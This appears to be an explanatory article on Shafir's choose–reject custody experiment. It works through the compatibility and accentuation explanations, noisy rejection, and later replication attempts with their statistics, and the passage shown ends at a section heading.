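# Shafir's custody problem: why the same parent can be both chosen and rejected more often

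## The custody experiment and Shafir's explanation

The custody problem is a short decision task that Eldar Shafir, a psychologist at Princeton University, used to test whether people show the same preferences when they choose an option as when they reject one. With only two options, choosing one is the same as rejecting the other, so the form of the request should make no difference. But Shafir (1993) reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* that options with marked strengths and weaknesses drew more than their share of both choices and rejections. Psychologists have since disagreed about the cause of this pattern, and more recently about whether it exists. The question matters beyond custody cases because economists, pollsters and psychologists all infer people's preferences from their answers, which may depend partly on how the question was asked.

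### Two parents, two questions

Participants imagined that they were serving on the jury in a sole-custody case over an only child, after a messy divorce. The economic, social and emotional facts were ambiguous, and the jurors had decided to go entirely by a few observations about each parent. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, go back over the original materials, in which the parents had these attributes:

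| Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|
| average income | above-average income |
| average health | minor health problems |
| average working hours | lots of work-related travel |
| reasonable rapport with the child | very close relationship with the child |
| relatively stable social life | extremely active social life |

One group then answered "To which parent would you award sole custody of the child?" A separate group read the same scenario and descriptions but answered "Which parent would you deny sole custody of the child?" The two groups totaled 170 people, about 85 in each.

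Parent B was the more common answer to both questions. In the first group, 64% awarded custody to Parent B, and in the second group, 55% denied custody to Parent B.

Shafir had designed the descriptions to have this effect. Parent B is the enriched option, the one with more positive and more negative features, and Parent A is the impoverished option, with few marked features of either kind. According to Shafir and Cheek, people in a pilot test saw Parent A's attributes as neutral, offering no strong reason to award custody or to deny it. They judged Parent B's income and closeness to the child highly positive, and the travel and health problems much more negative. The active social life came out near neutral. (The original ratings, made on paper, no longer exist.)

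### Why the percentages should add up to 100

Standard theories of choice assume that a person has an order of preference among the options before being asked, and that the question only reveals it. Equivalent ways of asking should therefore give the same ranking, a property called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compare this to measuring weight. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on a pan balance and see which side goes down. Other methods of weighing should put the objects in the same order, because each object has a definite mass. Watching for the pan that goes up would work just as well, and nobody would expect the same object to come out both heavier and lighter.

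Psychologists already knew by 1993 that preferences can fail this test. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) trace the evidence to experiments with gambles that began in 1968. Researchers offered people one bet with a high chance of a small win and another with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing are rather different tasks, though. A price is a sum of money, so setting one may draw attention to the money in the gamble. Awarding and denying custody seem much more alike, because both involve reading the same ten attributes and naming one of two parents. A discrepancy between them is therefore more surprising.

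The choose–reject sum measures the discrepancy. It is the percentage of people who choose an option when asked to choose, plus the percentage who reject that option when asked to reject. If people have the same preferences under both questions, the sum should be about 100%. Suppose 64% of the population would rather see the child live with Parent B. Then about 64% of the first group should award custody to Parent B. In the second group, the same 64% should deny custody to Parent A, and the remaining 36% should deny it to Parent B. The same holds for any starting percentage, provided the two groups differ only by chance, which is why people are assigned to them at random. It also holds if some people have no preference, as long as they pick at random under both questions.

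For Parent B the sum was 64 + 55, or 119. Another way to put the same result is to count how often Parent B ends up with the child. That happens in 64% of the verdicts in the first group. In the second it happens only when a juror denies custody to Parent A, which 45% did. The two descriptions are one quantity:

choose–reject sum = 100 + (64 − 45) = 119

Parent A's sum must then be 81, so it adds no evidence. Shafir and Cheek report a test statistic of z = 2.48 for the excess, so the sum is about two and a half standard errors above 100. If the two questions were equivalent, a departure at least that large in either direction would occur in a little more than one in a hundred experiments. The estimate is imprecise because the groups were small, and a 95% confidence interval around 119 runs from roughly 104 to 134.

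The evidence that most people would deny custody to Parent B is weak. The 55% who did so were some 47 people in a group of about 85, and a fair coin tossed 85 times would stray at least that far from an even split more than a third of the time. People therefore overstate the finding when they retell it, as they often do, as a majority wanting Parent B to have the child and a majority wanting the opposite. The evidence that the percentages awarding and denying custody to Parent B add up to more than 100 is a good deal stronger. Had only 50% denied custody, the sum would still have been 114.

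No participant in this experiment contradicted themselves, because each answered only one of the two questions. If everyone had answered both, with neither answer affecting the other, some people might have named Parent B twice, some might have named Parent A twice, and the rest would have been consistent, choosing one parent and rejecting the other. The choose–reject sum for Parent B equals 100, plus the percentage who would name Parent B twice, minus the percentage who would name Parent A twice. A sum of 119 therefore requires at least 19% of people to name Parent B twice. The figure would be higher if some people also named Parent A twice, but it need not be close to a majority. The custody result is compatible with four people in five having consistent preferences.

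### Compatibility

Shafir's explanation is that people give more weight to an option's strengths when they are choosing and more weight to its weaknesses when they are rejecting. People asked to award custody look for reasons to award it, and people asked to deny custody look for reasons to deny it. Parent B's closeness to the child is a reason to award custody and Parent B's travel is a reason to deny it, while Parent A gives people little reason to do either.

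The name for this idea, compatibility, comes from research on how people operate equipment. Four burners in a square are easier to control with four knobs in a square than with four knobs in a row. People respond faster and more accurately to a pair of lights when the left light goes with the left key and the right light with the right key. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (1990), Slovic, Griffin and Tversky extended the principle to how people weigh information. They hypothesized that a piece of information counts for more when it matches the kind of answer a person has to give. They argued that a mismatch requires extra mental steps, which take effort, make errors more likely and may reduce the information's impact. They also argued that the form of the answer may draw attention to the information that fits it.

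In one of their experiments, 77 Stanford students saw the 1986 market value, in billions of dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large companies. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both predictions ought to put the companies in the same order, but the students relied more on the fact given in the same units as their answer. The 1986 market value carried 64% of the weight in predictions of dollars and 32% in predictions of rank.

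That experiment differs from the custody problem because the students had to produce numbers and may have started from the number already in the right units. To try to rule this out, Slovic and colleagues showed 78 students pairs of imaginary pupils, one with the better letter grade in one course and the other with the better class rank in another. Half predicted which pupil would get the higher grade in history, and half predicted which would get the higher rank. Students picked the pupil with the better grade 56% of the time when predicting grades and 49% of the time when predicting ranks. So the effect persisted when people only had to choose between two pupils, though it was small, at seven percentage points.

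Slovic and colleagues also conceded that the theory has no independent way to measure how compatible a piece of information is with a response. The match is easy to see with stove knobs and almost as easy with dollars and ranks. It is plausible that strengths match choosing and weaknesses match rejecting, but that match is less obvious, and Shafir had to support it indirectly by testing what it predicts.

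A closer model for the custody problem was Tversky and Gati's work on similarity. In *Studies of Similarity* (1978), they proposed that people attend more to shared features when judging how similar two things are, and more to distinguishing features when judging how different they are. If so, a pair with many shared and many distinguishing features could seem both more similar and more different than a pair people know little about.

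To test this, they put together twenty sets of four countries, each with one pair that the Israeli students taking part knew well and one that they knew less well. Thirty students picked the pair in each set whose members were more similar, and another thirty picked the pair whose members were more different. For example, when the pairs were West and East Germany and Ceylon and Nepal, 66.7% of the first group picked the two Germanys as more similar, and 70.0% of the second group picked them as more different. Across all twenty sets, the two percentages for the well-known pair added up to 113.5 on average, significantly above the 100 expected if similarity and difference were opposites. The sum was above 100 in fourteen sets, exactly 100 in one and below 100 in five.

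Shafir's model has the same form, with strengths in the place of shared features and weaknesses in the place of distinguishing ones. Write v(positives) for the total value a person attaches to an option's good features, and v(negatives), a negative number, for the total value of its bad ones. The option is then worth

v(positives) + w · v(negatives)

where w is the weight of the weaknesses relative to the strengths. Compatibility amounts to the claim that w is smaller when people choose than when they reject. The values themselves stay put.

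Some invented numbers show how this can reverse a preference. Suppose the enriched option has good features worth +10 and bad features worth −8, and the impoverished option has +4 and −1. If w is 0.5 when choosing, the enriched option is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the impoverished option 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the person chooses the enriched one. If w rises to 1.5 when rejecting, the enriched option is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and the impoverished option 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the person rejects the enriched one. The enriched option leads by 6 on strengths and trails by 7 on weaknesses, so the ranking flips where 7w equals 6, at w = 6/7.

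This tipping point differs from person to person because people disagree about how much a close relationship or frequent travel matters. People whose tipping point lies above both weights favour the enriched option under either question, and those whose tipping point lies below both favour the impoverished option. Only people whose tipping point falls between the two weights favour a different option depending on the question. On this reading, 45% of the jurors would give the child to Parent B under either question, 36% would give the child to Parent A under either, and 19% would name Parent B both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it.

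If this explanation is right, the sum for the enriched option should exceed 100 whether that option is generally popular or unpopular, because a shift in w always works in the same direction. Also, nobody should both choose and reject the impoverished option, except by mistake.

### Seven more problems

The custody problem was one of eight. The others dealt with vacation spots, courses, lotteries, ice cream and, in one case, candidates for a town council (a sum of 113). Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, tabulate the 1993 results, and the remaining seven problems came out as follows:

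| Decision | People | Chose the enriched option | Rejected the enriched option | Choose–reject sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody: award or deny | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119 |
| Vacation spot: prefer or cancel | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115 |
| Course: take now or postpone | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110 |
| Two lotteries, first pair: choose or give up | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125 |
| Two lotteries, second pair: choose or give up | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117 |
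| Ice cream: choose or give up | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117 |
| Three lotteries: choose one or reject two | 139 | 61% | 56% | 117 |

All eight sums lay between 110 and 125. If choosing and rejecting were equivalent, and each sum were as likely to fall below 100 as above it, the chance of all eight exceeding 100 would be 1 in 256. That calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the problems were not wholly independent. Each participant, an undergraduate working with pencil and paper, answered two or three of them, with unrelated items in between. Still, the consistency across such different topics is better evidence than the custody result alone.

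In the table, the custody and three-lottery problems are the only ones in which a majority chose the enriched option under one question and a majority rejected it under the other. In the vacation problem, most people favoured the enriched spot under both questions: 67% preferred it, and 52% kept it by cancelling the other. The shift between questions is generally 10 to 25 percentage points, which reverses the majority only when opinion is fairly evenly divided to begin with.

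The wording of the custody problem also makes it a cleaner test than some of its companions. Jurors who deny custody give up nothing, whereas people who cancel a vacation or give up a lottery part with something they already have, at least in imagination, and may dislike that for separate reasons.

Each person answered only one of the two questions about a given problem, so none of the eight problems can test the other prediction, that nobody both chooses and rejects the impoverished option except by mistake.

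Confusion may also have contributed to the custody result. "Deny" is a less common request than "award", and a juror who misread it would name the parent they wanted to have custody. If 64% of jurors truly favoured Parent B, misreading alone could explain why 55% of the second group named Parent B only if about two thirds of that group misread the question. A smaller amount of misreading could still have inflated the sum of the two percentages.

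## The rival explanation: differences count for less when people reject

In 1995, two years after Shafir's paper, Yoav Ganzach reported the opposite pattern. People in his experiment saw job candidates in groups of three and either selected or rejected one from each group. One of the three was a filler whom few people would name, and the other two were an enriched candidate and an impoverished one, much like Shafir's pairs. According to *Selection Versus Rejection* (Chen, 2015), the enriched candidates did better when people were rejecting than when they were selecting, which corresponds to a choose–reject sum below 100.

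Ganzach argued that people should be more critical and dwell more on faults when choosing than when rejecting, because they are committed to what they choose. An employer, for example, has to live with the candidate they accept but not with the one they turn down. Compatibility predicts the opposite, that weaknesses weigh more in rejecting than in choosing.

### Wedell's reconciliation

In 1997 the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed an explanation that required neither kind of shift in weights. Shafir's enriched options were generally more attractive than the impoverished ones, while Ganzach's were less attractive. Wedell measured attractiveness by averaging the percentage of people who chose the enriched option and the percentage who kept it by rejecting the other one. For Parent B, that is the average of 64 and 45, or 54.5%. In both experiments, the more attractive option tended to do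 better when people were choosing than when they were rejecting.

Wedell called the effect accentuation. People feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and to justify it they have to tell the options apart, so any difference between the options counts for more when they choose. When they reject, the same difference counts for less, and their answers are closer to an even split. This holds whether the better option is enriched or impoverished.

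Under accentuation, unlike compatibility, each person ranks the parents the same way whether choosing or rejecting. A juror who thinks Parent B is slightly better still thinks so when asked which parent to deny custody, but that opinion has less influence on the answer.

To test the idea, Wedell wrote 26 problems in Shafir's style, with enriched options whose overall popularity ran from about 30% to 70%. Students either chose an option or rejected one. Wedell then plotted the percentage favouring each enriched option against its overall popularity, separately for choosing and rejecting. The slopes were 1.20 for choosing and 0.82 for rejecting, so when one enriched option was ten points more popular overall than another, the percentage favouring it was about twelve points higher among people choosing and eight points higher among people rejecting. Popular enriched options did better under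 choosing, as in Shafir's data, and unpopular ones did better under rejecting, as in Ganzach's. A second experiment, in which students considered potential roommates described by four adjectives each, also supported accentuation.

The two explanations make these predictions for the enriched option's choose–reject sum:

| The enriched option is | Compatibility | Accentuation |
|---|---|---|
| more attractive | above 100 | above 100 |
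| equally attractive | above 100 | 100 |
| less attractive | above 100 | below 100 |

The explanations predict effects in opposite directions only when the enriched option is the less attractive one. Pairs that are about equally attractive are also informative, but accentuation predicts no effect for them, and the absence of an effect is harder to establish than an effect in the other direction.

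### Why rejecting might blur the difference

Wedell's explanation was motivational, but the same pattern would appear if rejecting were simply harder and people made more mistakes at it. Chen developed this version, noisy rejection, in a dissertation at Purdue University and then in a 2017 article with Robert Proctor. Chen used Wedell's 26 problems and four new gambles, and ran the comparison seven times under different conditions:

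| Experiment | People recruited | Slope when choosing | Slope when rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students online | 250 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Students thinking aloud in a laboratory | 41 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Online workers, clearer instructions | 604 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Students online, clearer instructions | 601 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Students with eye-tracking | 49 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Online workers with a time limit | 606 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
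| Online workers made to wait | 600 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The line for choosing was significantly steeper in every experiment except the one in which people explained their thinking aloud. One weakness of the method is that overall popularity is the average of the two percentages on the plot, so if one slope is steeper than average, the other must be shallower. Chen dealt with this by asking 300 other people to rate each option separately. The pattern was similar when these ratings replaced overall popularity.

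Several findings suggested that rejecting is harder than choosing. Chen gave participants a practice question with a certain gain of $60 and a certain loss of $60. Across four experiments, 12.7% of those asked to reject an option rejected the gain, while 1.2% of those asked to choose picked the loss. Errors at these rates would have a modest effect on their own. If 64% of people preferred an option, its choice and rejection rates would add up to about 104%. Errors also do not fully explain the difference in slopes, which remained after Chen corrected people who failed the practice question and excluded those who could not say at the end what their task had been.

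The eye-tracking experiment was meant to show how people reached their decisions. If people compare options more closely when choosing, their eyes should move between the two options more often. If compatibility is right, they should look more at strengths when choosing and more at weaknesses when rejecting. Chen found neither pattern. People looked at each option for about six seconds in both tasks. Each pause of the eyes was slightly longer when they were rejecting, averaging 217 milliseconds against 211, which Chen took as a sign of greater mental effort. This is weak evidence, because when Chen analysed strengths and weaknesses separately, the difference shrank to three milliseconds and was no longer significant.

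The time-limit results also fit poorly with an explanation based on effort. If people discriminate less because the rejection task uses up their mental resources, hurrying them should make them discriminate even less, and extra time should help. Chen's time limit cut decision times roughly in half, but neither the limit nor the forced wait reliably changed the difference in slopes. Chen concluded that the process is relatively automatic. The motivational version has problems too. Chen cites a 2004 study by Meloy and Russo, who asked people how certain they were of their decisions and found no greater commitment when selecting than when rejecting.

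The consequences of noisy rejection are easy to work out. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, supposes that 50 + x per cent of people truly prefer option A, that choices reveal this exactly, and that errors in rejecting move the result r points towards an even split. Then 50 + x − r per cent keep A, and the rest reject it:

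choose–reject sum for A = (50 + x) + (50 − x + r) = 100 + r

Suppose 60% of people truly prefer A and the drift is five points. Then 60% choose A when asked to choose, while 55% keep it and 45% reject it when asked to reject. A's choice and rejection rates add up to 105%, and B's add up to 95%. These totals are the same whether or not A is the enriched option.

Random guessing can move the result towards an even split but not past it, so r cannot exceed x. If 60% prefer A, a group that guessed every answer when rejecting would give a sum of 110. For the sum to be higher, people would have to misread the question.

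Ganzach calls for an experiment with options that differ in attractiveness but not in enrichment. Greenacre (2016), in *Mean and Variability Effects in Decision Framing*, had already run a similar one with ordinary airline flights and rental cars. The 102 participants saw every pairing of eight products, and chose from each pair in one part of the experiment and rejected from it in another. When people were rejecting, the most popular flight won on average 0.66 fewer of its seven comparisons than when they were choosing, and the least popular won 0.64 more. Answers also varied more from person to person when people were rejecting, but only for the most and least popular products. Greenacre found this surprising, but noise would have that effect, since people already disagree about middling products. The differences disappeared in later experiments once people had become familiar with rejecting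 that kind of product.

The drift may reflect a real change in preference rather than error. Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, argue that people who are rejecting think more about the option they initially like less, and may come to prefer it if its features are appealing. Greenacre tracked the eyes of 30 students for signs of this and found that they divided their time among price, luggage, food and flight time in almost the same way whether they were choosing or rejecting. That counts against the idea for plain products like these flights, though more tempting features might hold people's attention differently.

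### Can accentuation explain the 1993 results?

Ganzach maintains that compatibility and accentuation explain Shafir's original results equally well, because the enriched option was the more attractive one in every problem. But it was the less attractive one in the town-council problem, where 398 people read about two candidates and said either which one they would vote for or which one they would not. The enriched candidate was named by only 21% of those asked whom they would vote for, and by 92% of those asked whom they would not. The candidate's overall popularity was therefore 14.5%, the average of the 21% who chose the candidate and the 8% who did not reject the candidate.

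Accentuation predicts a sum below 100 for such an unpopular option. The sum was 113, which fits compatibility instead. If the two groups were of equal size, that is more than three and a half standard errors above 100. The impoverished candidate was preferred by 58 points when people were choosing and by 84 when they were rejecting, so the difference between the candidates counted for more in rejection, whereas Wedell proposed that it would count for less.

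Wedell's reanalysis does not remove the difficulty. Wedell pooled Shafir's and Ganzach's problems and looked for a trend, and a trend can hold despite an exception. The exception may not be stable, since the sum was only 80 when Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the problem in 2021. But the exception is enough to show that accentuation does not explain the 1993 results as well as compatibility does.

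Accentuation predicts the direction of the effect in the other 1993 problems, but not its size. If it were the whole explanation, the sum should be close to 100 for options near an even split and should rise as the enriched option becomes more popular. Yet the sum was higher for Parent B, whose overall popularity was 54.5%, than for the enriched course, whose popularity was 70%. If Wedell's two lines cross at an even split, his slopes imply a sum of about 102 for Parent B and an average of about 105 for the six two-option problems in which the enriched option was more popular. The actual average for those six was 117.

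Wedell's method gives slopes of 1.03 for choosing and 0.97 for rejecting when applied to Shafir's seven two-option problems alone. The lines are almost parallel, with the choosing line about 17 points higher, as compatibility predicts. The town-council problem largely determines these slopes because it lies so far from the rest. Leaving it out does not help accentuation, because the sums for the other six problems tend to fall as the enriched option becomes more popular. Six problems are too few to make much of that, and all of them came from one study.

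### Both at once

The two explanations can both be true. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, Shafir listed accentuation among the "more interesting possibilities" when he responded in 2018 to a failed replication of the custody problem. Ganzach treats compatibility and accentuation as separate processes that can operate together, with compatibility depending on how widely an option's features vary and accentuation on how good they are on average.

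Suppose that compatibility adds five points to every enriched option's sum, while accentuation has the strength that Wedell measured. The two effects would cancel out for an enriched option with an overall popularity of about 37%, giving it a sum of 100. Less popular enriched options would have sums below 100, and more popular ones would have sums above it. A sum below 100 would therefore show only that accentuation had the stronger effect on that problem.

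This matters for the experiment Ganzach proposes as a decisive test, a preregistered study (one with its predictions and analysis fixed in advance) in which the impoverished options are the more attractive ones. Wedell and Chen had already tested many such pairs, and their results favoured accentuation. A new study could settle which process is stronger, but it should also include pairs that people find about equally attractive, to test whether compatibility operates at all. Chen makes the related point that a small change in the weights of strengths and weaknesses will rarely alter a decision when one option is clearly better.

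Chen's think-aloud experiment hints that compatibility can influence people's thoughts without changing their decisions. Participants mentioned strengths about equally often under both tasks, but those who were rejecting mentioned weaknesses about a quarter more often. Their choices, however, did not differ between the tasks. Of the 20 participants in the rejecting group, 12 began by selecting the option they wanted, until Chen reminded them of the task.

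Compatibility has better support when people judge options without having to choose between them. Ganzach acknowledges that a 1995 judgment experiment with Yaacov Schul produced a result consistent with compatibility. Downs and Shafir (1999), in *Why some are perceived as more confident and more insecure*, provide more detailed evidence. They described two businessmen to 117 Princeton students. Mike gave money to charity and did volunteer work but flirted with employees and smoked in public, while little about Jon bore on morality. When asked who was more moral, 52% named Mike. In a separate group asked who was more immoral, 72% named him, so the two percentages sum to 124.

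In another of their experiments, 200 people in Berkeley compared celebrities they knew well with less familiar ones. Whoopi Goldberg was paired with a less familiar celebrity, and 90% judged her the more confident of the two while 20% judged her the more insecure, a sum of 110. Only 31% judged Woody Allen more confident than Federico Fellini, but 88% judged him more insecure, a sum of 119. If people simply drew weaker distinctions when asked about insecurity, Goldberg's sum would be above 100 but Allen's would be below it. The eighteen sums for the better-known celebrities averaged 108, though four were below 100.

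When Chen had people rate how likely they were to choose or reject a single option, however, the wording made no detectable difference. Under the compatibility account, enriched options should have received better ratings from the people asked about choosing. Unlike the participants in the celebrity experiment, Chen's saw each option by itself.

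## Does the finding replicate?

In much of the debate between compatibility and accentuation, researchers took Shafir's 1993 results for granted. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) made the first published attempt to repeat any of them, as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings with large samples. It included the custody problem but none of Shafir's seven other problems. This was a direct replication, meaning that the researchers used the original materials and followed the original procedure as closely as they could.

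The 7,901 participants came from several countries, and this time Parent A was the more common answer to both questions. Only 45.5% of those asked to award custody named Parent B, as did 47.6% of those asked to deny it. The choose–reject sum for Parent B was therefore about 93, where Shafir had found 119. With so many participants the estimate is precise, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 91 to 95. Klein and colleagues put the effect at d = −0.13, compared with 0.35 in 1993. (The statistic d measures effects in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.)

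Compatibility predicts a sum above 100, so it does not fit this result. Accentuation does not fit well either, although Ganzach counts the result in its favour. Parent B's overall popularity was 49%, so close to an even split that the slopes Wedell measured imply a sum of 99.6. Random errors in rejecting cannot explain the result, because they would move Parent A's share of the verdicts towards 50% but not past it, and that share fell from 54.5% when people were awarding custody to 47.6% when they were denying it.

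According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, Shafir replied in 2018 that Klein and colleagues had tested one problem out of eight, that they had not varied the order in which people read about the parents, and that the attributes might have changed in meaning since 1993. The first objection limits what the result implies about the other problems, but it does not explain the result for this one.

The order of the parents might explain the whole reversal. Suppose that Parent A always came first, as in the original text, and that 7% of participants named the first parent they read about, whichever question they were asked. If everyone else had consistent preferences, Parent A's sum would be 107 and Parent B's would be 93. But this habit could not easily hide an effect as large as the original one, because more than a fifth of participants would have to name the first parent to turn a sum of 119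 into 93.

### All eight problems again

Chandrashekar and colleagues had designed their replication before they heard of Many Labs 2, and it met the first two objections. They used all eight problems and varied the order of the options. Their 1,026 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant either chose an option in every problem or rejected one in every problem.

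| Decision | Chose the enriched option | Rejected the enriched option | Choose–reject sum | Sum in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8 | 119 |
| Vacation spot | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8 | 115 |
| Course | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1 | 110 |
| Two lotteries, first pair | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0 | 125 |
| Two lotteries, second pair | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6 | 117 |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3 | 117 |
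| Town council | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2 | 113 |
| Three lotteries | 68.1% | 21.8% | 89.9 | 117 |

The custody sum has a confidence interval of roughly 96 to 108, which rules out an effect as large as Shafir's estimate but not a small one. The vacation, course and ice cream sums were also too close to 100 to distinguish from no effect. Both two-lottery problems replicated, and the town-council problem showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

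Chandrashekar and colleagues count the three-lottery problem as a second reversal, but the figures do not support this. Their article describes people giving up one lottery and then another. If the percentages covered both rejections, they would add up to 200 across the three lotteries, but they add up to 100. *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility*, by Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, lists only one rejection question, "Which one would you give up?" The 21.8% therefore seems to be the share who gave up the enriched lottery first, or who gave it up when they could discard only one.

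With three options and one rejection, the percentages of people choosing and rejecting the enriched lottery should not be expected to add up to 100, because a person who ranks it second will neither choose nor reject it. The results could have come from people with consistent preferences, of whom 68.1% ranked the enriched lottery first, 10.1% second and 21.8% last.

Across all eight problems, the average effect was d = −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03. Without the three lotteries, the simple average is still only about 0.02. But large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and here two sums were well above 100 and one was well below.

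Chandrashekar and colleagues tested whether accentuation could explain these differences. They fitted a logistic regression to the 7,182 answers to the seven two-option problems. It modelled the probability that a person favours the enriched option, using the person's task (choosing or rejecting), the option's overall popularity, and an interaction between the two, which measures whether popularity matters more in one task than in the other. The probability of favouring the enriched option rose more steeply with its popularity when people were choosing than when they were rejecting, as accentuation predicts.

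Wedell's simpler method gives slopes of 1.31 for choosing and 0.69 for rejecting when applied to these seven problems. The lines cross where the enriched option's popularity is about 53%. If compatibility had also increased every enriched option's sum, the lines should have crossed below 50%.

The slopes come from only seven problems, and three of these largely determine them. The enriched candidate had an overall popularity of 19% and the enriched lotteries about 75%, while the other four options lay between 46% and 57%, where accentuation predicts little effect. The popularity measure also comes from the same answers that the model is meant to explain. To get around this, Chandrashekar and colleagues had participants rate each option from "very bad" to "very good" after each decision, and these ratings produced the same pattern.

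The ratings also suggest that many of the people asked to reject a candidate made mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the impoverished candidate an average of 3.65 and the enriched candidate 2.13. People asked to choose a candidate gave almost the same ratings, 3.81 and 2.03. Yet 29.1% of the rejecting group rejected the impoverished candidate, while only 9.3% of the choosing group voted for the enriched one. The rejecting group was asked which candidate they would "decide to not vote for", and anyone who overlooked the "not" would have named the candidate they preferred.

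Errors of this kind could account for most of the results. Suppose that on every problem 24% of the people asked to reject an option named the one they wanted to keep. Applied to the choosing group's answers, that assumption predicts the rejection rate to within about two percentage points in six of the seven two-option problems. It fails for the course problem, where it predicts that 48% would postpone the enriched course, but 41% did. Random guessing would have the same effect, but nearly half the group would have had to guess. Either way, the error rate would be far above the 12.7% who rejected a certain gain in Chen's experiments.

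Ganzach suggests that the rate might have been so high because workers on Mechanical Turk probably put in less effort than Shafir's Princeton students and had weaker verbal skills. This would have hurt their performance more when rejecting, which is the harder task. But Chandrashekar and colleagues found that their results did not change when they excluded people who failed attention checks, had poor English or admitted not taking the survey seriously. This is evidence against general carelessness, though someone can pass an attention check and still misread a question.

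The procedure also changed. The online participants answered all eight problems in a row, without the unrelated items that had separated them in 1993, and rated the options after each problem. Rating each option as a whole may have encouraged people to judge later options as wholes too, whether they were asked to choose or reject.

### Are they still the same two parents?

Ganzach also considers Shafir's third objection, that the attributes are dated. The two problems that replicated involve only probabilities and sums of money. The other five two-option problems depend on attitudes to things like nightlife, health food, work travel and bragging about promiscuity, which may differ between students in 1993 and online workers decades later. But the enriched lotteries in the two problems that replicated were also by far the most popular enriched options, so accentuation would predict the effect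 in the same two problems.

Shafir and Cheek develop the objection with an example from Downs and Shafir's celebrity study. In the 1990s Americans knew Ronald Reagan much better than John Major. When asked which was more confident, 61% named Reagan, and when asked which was more insecure, 71% did. Under the compatibility account, this happened because people knew more about Reagan, so the result should fade as they forget him. Repeating the study with the same names would test whether Reagan was still famous, so a fair test of the theory would need new names.

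To find out whether something similar had happened to the two parents, Shafir and Cheek asked 172 online participants in 2022 how good or bad each attribute was for a parent to have. The scale ran from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral:

| Parent A | Rating | Parent B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| average income | 1.24 | above-average income | 2.78 |
| average health | 1.74 | minor health problems | −0.19 |
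| average working hours | 2.03 | lots of work-related travel | −1.85 |
| reasonable rapport with the child | 2.42 | very close relationship with the child | 4.24 |
| relatively stable social life | 2.62 | extremely active social life | −0.44 |

Parent A, whom people had supposedly seen as neutral in 1993, now got positive ratings on all five attributes. The ratings add up to 10.1 for Parent A and 4.5 for Parent B. Parent B's two strengths alone total 7.0, which is still less than Parent A's total, so on this measure Parent B no longer had more in their favor.

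The totals are a rough measure, since closeness to the child may matter more than everything else combined. People in the 2021 replication did not prefer Parent A, and they rated the two parents as almost equally good. Parent B's overall popularity was 53.4%, close to the 54.5% in 1993.

Opinions of work travel may have changed more than once. Shafir and Cheek report that people saw it as highly negative in the late 1980s, as neutral in late 2017 and as negative again in 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic. They have since lost some of the 2017 data. A second survey, of 164 people, provides little support for the pandemic explanation, because heavy work travel scored −2.31 "during COVID times" and −1.99 outside them.

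### Two updated versions

Shafir and Cheek used the ratings to write two new custody problems. In the first, they replaced almost every attribute, giving Parent A five roughly neutral ones and Parent B three strengths and two weaknesses. In the second, they left Parent B unchanged from 1993 and replaced three of Parent A's attributes with less appealing ones.

| First version, Parent A | First version, Parent B | Second version, Parent A | Second version, Parent B |
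|---|---|---|---|
| not great at telling jokes | fairly close relationship with child | average income | above-average income |
| needs to travel occasionally | above-average income | average health | very close relationship with the child |
| has minor bouts of insomnia once in a while | light working hours | needs to travel occasionally | extremely active social life |
| mild dietary restrictions | has a couple of drinks almost every night | not very strict about household rules | lots of work-related travel |
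| did not finish college | not very strict about following household rules | goes out for a drink or two with friends occasionally | minor health problems |

The effect returned in both versions. In the first, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to Parent B and 57% denied it, a sum of 128. In the second, with 564, the figures were 67% and 52%, which give the same sum as in 1993, 119. Shafir and Cheek recruited the participants through Prolific, another recruitment website, and excluded those who failed an attention check or would not confirm that they had answered non-randomly. Online recruitment alone therefore does not make the effect disappear.

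Parent B's overall popularity was 57% in the first version and 57.5% in the second, so compatibility and accentuation both predict sums above 100. The direction of these results therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The size of the sums is more informative. With the slopes Wedell measured, accentuation would produce sums of only about 103. The first version's sum was 128. If 71% truly preferred Parent B and everyone asked to deny custody had guessed, it would have been 121. Only 43% left the child with Parent B when denying custody, and a result that far below an even split would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Misreading could explain the 43% only if two thirds of the group had misread the question. So the first version gives compatibility some support. The second gives less, because 52% is too close to an even split to rule out guessing.

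Comparing the second version with the 2021 replication also supports compatibility. Parent B was identical in both, but Parent A had become less appealing. As expected, the percentage awarding custody to Parent B rose, from 54.3% to 67%. If people had the same preferences under both questions, the percentage denying custody to Parent B should have fallen by a similar amount, from 47.5% to about 35%, but it rose to 52%. Parent A's new attributes seem to have given people less reason to award custody to Parent A without giving them much reason to deny it. However, the two studies used different websites and were run several years apart, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the participants.

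### The replicators' reply

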